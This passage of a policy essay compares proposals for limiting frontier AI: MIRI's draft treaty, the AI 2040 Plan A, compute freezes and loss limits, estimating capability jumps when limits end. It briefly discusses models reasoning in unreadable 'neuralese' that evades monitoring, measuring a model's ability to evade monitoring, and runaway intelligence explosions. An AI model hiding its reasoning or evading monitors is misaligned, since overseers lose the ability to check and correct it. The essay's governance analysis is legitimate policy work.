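A country that leaves the treaty must give 12 months' notice. During that year, it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and equipment for making advanced chips, under the coalition's supervision. It would then have its share of the stored ideas but would lack the hardware to use them. This is a sensible protection against an overhang, since governments can remove chips but not what researchers know.

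A government determined to build superintelligence might refuse to comply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and kept developing weapons despite sanctions. Their draft would allow other countries to respond with force as a last resort. Chips would be available to start training quickly, because the agreement lets data centres keep running existing models. Under the team's assumptions about chip speed, 100,000 H100s would complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in just under four months.

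Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed the exit terms of arms-control and environmental treaties, including the Washington Naval Treaty. None specifies criteria for ending the whole treaty once its purpose has been achieved. Most of the exit terms deal with a country that wants to leave early. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the limits. He expects the compute limit to rise in gradual steps.

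As Finke also points out, a fixed date has the drawback that developers who are confident a limit will expire can spend the remaining time preparing for it. MIRI's agreement has no end date, so researchers under it would have less reason to design methods for large runs. Finke proposes only four months' notice for withdrawal, based on the fastest construction of a large data centre so far. That may be enough for members to stay ahead of a rival that has just bought chips, but it is very little time to find out whether ten years of untested methods are dangerous.

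### Scientific freedom and enforcement

The most obvious objection to the research ban is that governments shouldn't tell scientists what they may study. Scher and colleagues reply that they are describing what it would take to prevent superintelligence, not a policy they would otherwise want. They hope the ban will have a negligible effect outside AI but accept that it might have to be fairly broad within the field. They cite as precedents the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone discovered it, and the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists voluntarily ruled out some dangerous experiments with DNA.

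These precedents don't settle whether such a ban would be lawful. In 1979, the government tried to stop a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on the nuclear secrecy rule. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), co-written by one of the agreement's drafters, raises the objection that classifying AI research would be a "classic prior restraint", meaning that the government would block speech before publication, which US courts rarely allow.

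Tracking researchers could also help an authoritarian government. The team answers that the present course is more dangerous, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence could give perhaps one to ten people enormous power. That is a serious argument, but only for readers who expect superintelligence soon.

Enforcement is difficult because about half of the innovations Barnett studied used less computing power than eight H100s provide, and Scher calls a cluster of that size effectively undetectable. MIRI doubts that inspectors could reliably find even clusters of 16 H100s.

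Scher answers that small experiments aren't enough to advance the frontier. Testing whether an idea works at scale requires larger experiments, which inspectors can detect more easily. This is a good reply for the purpose of preventing superintelligence. For the overhang argument, it suggests that a partly successful ban would do more to stop researchers from testing ideas than from discovering them. The stock would then contain many ideas like Muon before Moonshot tried it on larger models and found its faults.

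The team also relies on the small number of people to monitor. It estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills to contribute. Scher lists 28 ways to enforce the restrictions, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, automated reviews of company code, and sting operations.

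Automated research weakens this part of the reply. When the team drafted the agreement in 2025, it wasn't clear to them that existing AI systems could do much to advance AI research. By June 2026, Scher expected AI to be doing a substantial share of the research, perhaps all of it, when an agreement took effect. An automated researcher is easy to copy and harder to find than a human one. Governments could monitor AI systems much more closely than people without raising the same legal objections, but only in data centres they know about. A few hidden machines running capable research agents could keep adding to the stock even if every human researcher obeyed the law.

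### The jump after a ten-year halt

Suppose the agreement holds for ten years and then ends suddenly, and the largest run grows from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The extra compute alone multiplies effective compute by 1,000. The table applies the jump formula to three stocks of ideas, chosen as illustrations rather than forecasts.

| Stock of ideas | Factor added by ideas | Total jump |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1,000 |
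| **Steady progress:** threefold a year, with every idea unused and transferring fully | 59,049 | 59 million |
| **Ten small ideas:** each worth 1.3 in small runs, simply multiplied | 13.8 | 13,800 |
| The same ten, allowing for overlap | 5.8 | 5,800 |
| The same ten, also shrinking with scale | 1.6 | 1,600 |
| **One growing idea:** worth 2 at 10²² FLOP, unused in larger runs | 11 | 11,000 |
| The same idea, already in use at 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.8 | 2,800 |

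#### Steady progress

The first stock is the annual rate compounded over ten years, so the rate matters most. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of about three to four times a year. A rate of 4 would give a factor of over a million, while 1.7 would give about 200.

The figure also assumes that the research ban has no effect. If effort fell to 10% of its old level, the more pessimistic end of Scher's guess, and research speed scaled with the square root of effort, ten years of work would produce about as much as three years did before. The factor would then be 32, or 3 if effort fell to 1%.

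The figure of 59,049 has another problem as an estimate of an overhang. If those ideas worked at every scale, an illegal run of only 10²² FLOP, which sixteen H100s could do in a week, would have an effective compute of almost 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That exceeds the actual compute of today's largest pretraining runs, which is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the figure that Mohri and colleagues used. Anyone who had the ideas could therefore evade the ceiling long before it lifted. This supports the drafters' worry about research more than it supports the claim that a sudden end to the ceiling would be the main danger.

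The assumption that developers couldn't use any of the progress is also doubtful. Epoch AI thinks most software progress may come from better data. The draft's controlled methods include ways of selecting and generating data, and inspectors would see the data for monitored runs. But they might find it hard to tell whether a collection of text had been improved or just changed. If better data entered those runs, it would add little or nothing to the jump.

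#### Ten small ideas

The combined gain from ten modest ideas depends on how much they overlap and whether their gains last. Multiplying ten 1.3-fold gains gives a 13.8-fold gain. In the tests by Gundlach and colleagues, the combined gain was 7.9-fold, which on a logarithmic scale is about 67% of the predicted 21.7-fold. Reducing the 13.8-fold gain by the same proportion on that scale gives 5.8-fold.

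That adjustment is uncertain because the comparison included the change from LSTMs to Transformers. The four smaller improvements since then are more like the ideas imagined here. They imply a combined gain of 1.8 or 7.8 for the ten ideas, depending on how one compares the training curves.

The lowest figure, 1.6, also assumes that each gain shrinks as much as Muon's did in the tests by Wen and colleagues, from 1.4 to 1.1. Better tuning might have prevented most of that decline, so 1.6 is probably too pessimistic for well-prepared ideas. It may be about right for ideas that researchers tested hastily and in secret. Ideas that failed completely would reduce the total further.

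#### One growing idea

The third stock depends on how quickly the gain grows with compute. The example assumes it grows as C^0.15, so a gain of 2 at 10²² FLOP becomes 4 at 10²⁴ and about 11 at 10²⁷. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew more than twice as fast on a logarithmic scale. With an exponent of 0.33, the gain at 10²⁷ FLOP would be about 89, and with no growth it would still be 2.

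If the idea was already on the Whitelist, developers would have its fourfold gain at the ceiling, and the jump when the limits ended would be only the remaining factor of 2.8, a quarter of what it would otherwise be. The technical body could therefore make the final jump smaller by approving the idea earlier. But that would make models below the ceiling more capable, so it would first have to be confident that a run with four times the effective compute was safe. If there were a large stock of such ideas, it could hardly approve them all without also lowering the compute limit.

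#### Compared with models people already have

These totals start from the largest run allowed during the halt, but people would still be using older models trained far above the ceiling. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP has only about twice the compute of today's largest pretraining runs. The first model after the halt would have about 12 times the effective compute of a model from one of those runs if the stored ideas multiplied effective compute by 5.8, and about 3 times if they multiplied it by 1.6. This comparison is more useful than the thousandfold increase to a government worried about abilities that no existing model has, and the quality of the stored ideas matters much more under it.

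## AI 2040 and its critics: whether to hold back compute or algorithms

MIRI's draft treaty would restrict both chips and research. *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes a deal under which both continue but governments decide which discoveries developers may use. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario in which AI progress runs out of control. In the new scenario, which the group recommends and calls Plan A, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

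### How Plan A treats algorithms

*Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) describes a deal in which the two governments would jointly control the supply of new AI chips and trace the existing ones, of which the team thinks they could find 98.5%. The chips would go to licensed data centres that both sides inspect. Companies would keep training models there, under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s they would pause at about the level of the most gifted humans and use models at that level to work on alignment.

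Research would be almost completely open. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a 2026 essay by a METR researcher, describes this as letting anyone see a company's training code, architecture designs and scaling curves, and run any experiment that its own researchers can run. Model weights (the trained parameters) would stay secret, even from researchers. A consortium led by the two governments would review the published methods and could ban any it considered too dangerous.

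Under Plan A, a banned method would therefore be public but illegal to use. Under MIRI's treaty, publishing it would also be illegal. Plan A would probably produce a much larger and better documented stock of unused ideas than the treaty would, since researchers could build on one another's work.

The METR researcher supports openness because it makes rules easier to write and enforce. Outside scientists could look for dangers that nobody had thought to ask about, and rival companies would notice violations. The researcher also accepts that openness has major drawbacks, because companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead over China.

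### Why the authors prefer progress through compute

In the scenario, the consortium tries to get most improvement from larger training runs. Governments can count chips and switch them off, but they can't take back an algorithm that has spread. A published method would also help hidden projects, whereas extra chips in an inspected data centre would not. Alexander says the team allowed for a government that hides 1.5% of its chips, and estimates that a project using those chips would need more than a decade to set off runaway progress. Better algorithms would shorten that time.

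For the same reason, AI 2040 recommends that regulators encourage improvements that are hard to copy or that only large projects can use, such as huge libraries of training tasks, software designed for particular chips, and scale-dependent algorithms. This would help against small hidden projects. But if the consortium later banned some of the scale-dependent algorithms, the stock of banned ideas would contain those most useful to a government that broke the deal using a full-sized data centre.

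*AI 2040* also predicts that openness would reduce the incentive to search for new algorithms, because a company couldn't keep a discovery to itself. A commenter in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks this neglects the advantage of being first. Another points out that most of the advances behind today's models, including the Transformer, came from researchers who published freely. This is a strong objection, because openness makes it easier for researchers to build on each other's discoveries, even though it removes one motive for research.

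Holding back algorithms rather than compute also has a safety benefit, which even critics accept. A large model that writes out its reasoning in ordinary language is easier to monitor than a smaller, more efficient one that reasons in "neuralese", internal numbers that people can't read. If developers can get the same capability by using more compute, they can put off using the more efficient design.

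A complete halt would avoid most of these choices, but Alexander doubts that one would last. New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. *AI 2040* proposes finishing the safety work within a decade or two, before its own agreement fails or hidden projects catch up. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who doubts the plan would work as written but thinks it might produce enough evidence of danger to persuade leaders to shut AI development down.

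### The dry-tinder criticism

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson worries about what happens if the agreement fails after years of building data centres. He compares the plan to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then studies it using large structures made of dry wood. The wood represents compute and banned techniques.

The feared outcome is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research and the resulting better systems speed it up further. Davidson calculates from the plan's figures that total compute would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and the start of 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. He also uses the team's estimate that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. A breakdown in 2033 would then lead to an explosion 25 times as fast as one in 2030, and a breakdown in 2040 to one about 600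 times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 might take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

The result depends heavily on the factor of five. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, the AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in compute would slow an intelligence explosion sixfold, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. The table applies both that range and the assumption that research speed rises with the square root of compute to Davidson's compute figures.

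| Speed-up from ten times the compute | Breakdown in 2033 | Breakdown in 2040 | Time in 2040 for a year's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 (square root) | 10× | 100× | 3.7 days |
| 3.5 (low end) | 12× | 150× | 2.4 days |
| 5 (Davidson) | 25× | 625× | 14 hours |
| 6 (central estimate) | 36× | 1,296× | 7 hours |
| 8 (high end) | 64× | 4,096× | 2 hours |

Nobody has observed AI research with 10,000 times today's compute, so the figures in the 2040 column are very speculative. But even the lowest one would mean progress too fast for governments to follow.

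Davidson adds that more countries and companies would own enough compute to start such an explosion. Each might fear that another would start one secretly, and be tempted to act first. The accumulated compute could therefore make the agreement less stable, as well as making its collapse more dangerous.

How much this matters depends on how great the danger would be without the plan. If an intelligence explosion in 2030 would almost certainly be fatal, a faster one later can't be much worse. Davidson worries more about the case in which a compute shortage would have prevented an explosion altogether. The plan could then create a danger that would not otherwise have existed.

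### Using the banned techniques

Davidson thinks a defector could gain a large advantage almost instantly by applying every banned technique. The legal obstacle would certainly vanish at once. The defector would already have the chips, and the techniques would be public.

The engineering would take longer, at least for human teams. Moonshot needed several months to adapt Muon alone to very large models, and a defector might have dozens of techniques to adapt. But under Plan A, a defector would have millions of AI systems as good as the best human engineers, and far more compute for testing. Open research would also let people outside the defecting country find many faults in advance, provided the consortium allowed small experiments with banned methods. The delay seems more likely to be days or weeks than months, though nothing in the history of AI allows a good estimate.

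One commenter in the same online discussion says that about 90% of algorithmic progress has depended on scale, so a small laboratory is unlikely to discover a method that produces superintelligence on modest hardware. The results of Gundlach and colleagues imply a similar figure, 88%. Radical improvements that work mainly at low compute do seem to have been rare.

This is a reasonable reply to critics who fear that someone will publish an extremely efficient algorithm that anyone can run. It doesn't address Davidson's scenario, in which the defector has enormous data centres. It also doesn't show that discovery needs much compute, as the Transformer's history makes clear.

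### The threat to destroy data centres

*AI 2040* anticipates the problem of accumulated compute. It proposes that the United States and China each make their data centres easy for the other to destroy. Most American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and most Chinese ones in Canada, within America's. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted permission from the other country to keep running. A country that cheated would lose its compute, so it should have no reason to try.

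Davidson doubts that the other country could detect cheating within days and destroy the data centres before the cheater had copied its models and methods elsewhere. He is even less confident that the other country's leaders would choose to attack. The fear of retaliation that discourages a nuclear attack would here discourage the punishment, because China would expect to lose its own data centres if it destroyed America's. To stop the United States from rebuilding, China would also have to destroy chip factories and automated industry, which by then might be most of the economy.

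China would have another reason to hesitate. Under the plan, it would have a little over half as much compute as the United States in 2040. Each country would have some chips in storage that neither threat could reach, in proportion to what it owned before the deal. If both countries carried out their threats, only those chips would be left, and China would have a tenth as much compute as the United States.

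Davidson suggests that governments could let highly reliable AI systems order the destruction without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then cause the economic disaster that the threat was meant to prevent.

Destroying data centres would also leave both countries, and everyone else, with the published descriptions of the banned techniques, and whoever rebuilt first could use them. The threat therefore addresses the compute overhang much better than the overhang of ideas.

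### Work that cannot go faster

A further objection is that some research takes time however much compute is available. If an experiment takes a week, more chips let researchers run more experiments that week, but they still have to wait for the results before planning the next round.

Suppose a tenth of the year's work in Davidson's example can't be sped up and the rest goes 625 times as fast. The fixed part takes 36.5 days and the rest about half a day, so the year's work takes 37 days instead of 14 hours. If only a hundredth of the work is fixed, the total is about four days. For a breakdown in 2033, with a speed-up of 25, the total is about 50 days if a tenth is fixed and 18 days if a hundredth is.

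The size of the fixed part is unknown, and researchers might find ways around some delays, but the objection makes the figure of less than a day look unlikely. The objection matters most for the threat to destroy data centres, because a government that needs several days to confirm a violation and decide what to do might manage this within 37 days but would probably fail within four.

### Freezing compute instead

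Davidson somewhat tentatively prefers to start with the opposite policy, in which governments would halt construction of data centres and chip factories while capability rose slowly through better algorithms. Since developers would use approved ideas as they appeared, existing models would already contain most of the value of those ideas when the freeze ended. Developers would then need new chips before they could scale up much further.

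Building those chips would take time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time needed to bring new capacity into use. A 100-fold expansion after a freeze would therefore add about two years. The estimate is for companies in a growing industry, so the delay could be longer if factories had closed or skilled workers had left during the freeze.

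This policy has two serious disadvantages. Algorithms leak to hidden projects more easily than chips do, so holding back legal compute while improving algorithms would help those projects catch up. Davidson suggests improving security and favoring algorithms that need large amounts of compute or special hardware to work well. Developers would also sooner reach efficient designs whose reasoning people can't read. Davidson replies that someone must eventually learn to make those designs safe, unless governments want to ban them permanently.

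The policy's success also depends on how quickly algorithms improve when compute is fixed. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, algorithmic progress depends on the growth of compute, so software alone cannot produce runaway progress. If they are right, a compute freeze would also slow algorithmic progress, leaving regulators with much less to do. Davidson thinks runaway progress might be possible with fixed compute, in which case governments would also have to limit how quickly developers adopted new algorithms.

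His best argument is that switching from a compute freeze to Plan A would be easier than the reverse. If new algorithms proved unsafe, governments could allow more chips, though building them would take a while. If Plan A proved unstable, governments would have to persuade companies and voters to destroy an enormous investment. The argument is convincing as long as nobody releases an algorithm during the freeze that governments later regret, since they couldn't withdraw that either.

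In its follow-up, the AI Futures Project says that a version of Plan A could control capability mainly by limiting compute, and that this would be easier to enforce. The group also lists as an open question how much a limit on large experiments would slow algorithmic progress. If it would not slow progress much, the group says, Plan A may need another method of control, such as a limit on total compute.

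### Restricting the supply of chips

One commenter on the announcement favours a variant that would go further, called Plan A*, in which heavy restrictions on compute supply slow algorithmic progress without regulating it directly. The commenter thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. A respondent in the same exchange ranks it among about five plans that can compete with the published one.

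Another commenter proposes destroying many existing chips, the factories that make them and the specialised equipment those factories need. Governments could then watch for attempts to rebuild, which the commenter thinks would take 10 to 20 years. Ideas could still accumulate during that time, but researchers would have few computers to test them on, and AI capabilities wouldn't jump immediately if the agreement collapsed.

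One reply warns that a secret stock of 100,000 chips, which would matter little in a world full of legal data centres, could be decisive in a world without them. Over a decade, a project using those chips might improve its algorithms by a factor of 10 to 100 and come close to automating AI research. But the commenter also argues that chips mostly wear out after about five years and that espionage would probably expose the project. If chips do wear out that quickly, a hidden project without a hidden factory would become weaker each year unless its algorithms improved faster than its hardware failed.

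The same commenter has little faith in the consortium's ability to regulate algorithms. In the commenter's hypothetical example, an Indian company publishes a method for making its model more pleasant to use. Academics slowly notice that the method also makes the model smarter, but by then other companies have copied it and world leaders have more urgent disputes to settle. The commenter doubts that such regulation would slow progress by more than a factor of two.

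The story is fictional, but useful techniques would be hard to recognise in practice, particularly those involving training data, which MIRI's inspectors would also struggle to judge. If the consortium often missed such techniques, developers would use them. Capability would then rise faster than planned, but fewer unused techniques would remain when the agreement ended.

### Limiting how well a model predicts text

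A ceiling on training compute doesn't account for how well a developer uses that compute. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report, cites Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP per training run, often far less. A ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP wouldn't have stopped these models, some of which advanced the frontier.

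OpenAI has proposed measuring the model instead. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be "beyond our control" if it were vastly beyond our understanding. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that companies would have to show that their safeguards worked before passing each limit.

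*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) gives perplexity as the suggested yardstick, which Jakub Pachocki had proposed a week earlier when he published OpenAI's loss record. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the pretraining loss. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, meaning the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. A limit on perplexity is therefore equivalent to a limit on loss.

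Such a limit counts algorithmic gains as soon as developers use them. Let E₀ be the compute needed to reach the limit with the methods in use when it begins. With new methods whose gain is g(C), a developer may train with compute C only as long as

C × g(C) ≤ E₀

Suppose the limit on effective compute, E₀, is 10²⁵ FLOP and better methods make training 10 times as efficient. A developer using them would reach the limit with a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. If the limit were instead 10²⁵ FLOP of raw compute, the developer could use the same methods in a full-sized run and get 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute. A METR staff member whom Mowshowitz quotes prefers limiting perplexity to limiting compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to have come from using compute more efficiently.

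But stopping the gains from raising capability also stores them. If the limit ends and the next run uses C₁ of compute,

jump = C₁ × g(C₁)/E₀

This has the same form as the jump after a ceiling that barred developers from using new ideas. A loss limit doesn't ban any ideas, but it lets developers use better pretraining methods only to make models of the same quality with less compute. This frees chips for other work, and developers get the full gain from those methods when the limit lifts.

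Developers would also have less recent experience with large runs, because the runs needed to reach the limit would keep shrinking. In the example, the largest legal run with the best methods falls from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP. A gain confirmed at that size might not hold in a run a thousand times larger.

One advantage is that outsiders could measure part of the stock. If companies reported how much compute they needed to reach the limit, a fall from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP would reveal a tenfold gain in efficiency. Inspectors under MIRI's treaty would not have that figure.

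### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and lead author of the 2020 scaling laws paper, replied on 4 December. He calls loss an excellent research tool and wants companies to share measurements, but gives three reasons not to base a limit on loss alone. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese report, summarises these reasons with figures from his article.

Loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's o3 even scored higher than GPT-4.5 (149 against 137) despite having a higher loss (about 0.902 against 0.876).

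Developers could also change the measured loss by adjusting how they train or how the test is formatted, without a matching change in capability. A limit on loss would push them towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous than progress in pretraining. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how quickly the figures fall but not the figures themselves. Companies would need a common test before they could agree on a single number.

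In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress might continue under such a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models (models that anyone can download and that work through problems before answering), capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Using a different kind of text to measure perplexity hardly changed the result. If the same holds for the leading companies, a fixed limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress, stretching two years' worth to nearly four.

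Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to those companies. The result also covers years without a limit, when developers could spend their effort on pretraining. Under a limit, they would probably move staff and chips to reinforcement learning, so progress might slow by less than half.

Ideas about reinforcement learning would therefore mostly go into use instead of accumulating. They could still add to a jump when the limit rose, because the same methods may achieve more with a better pretrained model.

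Kaplan proposes combining several measures, including overall capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A limit on overall capability would count gains from both pretraining and reinforcement learning. But unused methods of both kinds would also accumulate, so companies would have more of them when the limit ended.

### What each design stores

The designs lead to different jumps even if researchers make the same discoveries. Suppose the largest run is 10²⁵ FLOP when a policy begins, and that after ten years researchers have ideas that give a tenfold gain at every scale. If the policy lets chip stocks grow, developers have enough chips for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. The last column shows how much the effective compute of the largest run would rise if the policy suddenly ended.

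| Design | What accumulates | Who holds it | What would release it | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed FLOP ceiling, new ideas allowed | Chips that no single run may use together | Companies and governments | Repeal, expiry or evasion | 100 |
| *AI 2040*, all new ideas banned | Published techniques | Everyone, though few have the chips to use them fully | A breakdown of the deal or a secret violation | 10 |
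| Compute freeze, new ideas allowed | Very little, apart from ideas that need more compute | Researchers and developers | New chip production | 1 at first |
| Chip industry dismantled | Ideas that few people can test | Researchers and any hidden projects | Rebuilding over 10 to 20 years | None at first |
| Fixed loss limit | Chips and better pretraining methods | Each company, largely in secret | A decision to raise the limit, or a company that ignores it | 1,000 |

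The loss limit has the largest jump because it holds models at the weakest level while both chips and ideas improve. Plan A has a small jump because developers have already used the extra chips to train larger models. The consortium would probably allow some of the new ideas, which would make the jump even smaller.

These figures cover only the first large model after the policy ends. Davidson's criticism is about later models, which researchers could develop much faster with the compute built up under Plan A. A government that feared a sudden new ability would, based on these figures, prefer Plan A to a fixed loss limit, while one that feared runaway research would prefer the compute freeze.

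Raising a limit in steps would help most where the stored jump is largest. The loss limit's 1,000-fold jump could be split into three tenfold steps, and the FLOP ceiling's jump into two. Regulators could test the new models after each step and stop if the gains were larger than expected. Altman and Brockman's proposal includes such steps, but it depends on companies agreeing to them. A company that refused could release all its stored ideas at once, which would give its rivals a strong reason to do the same.
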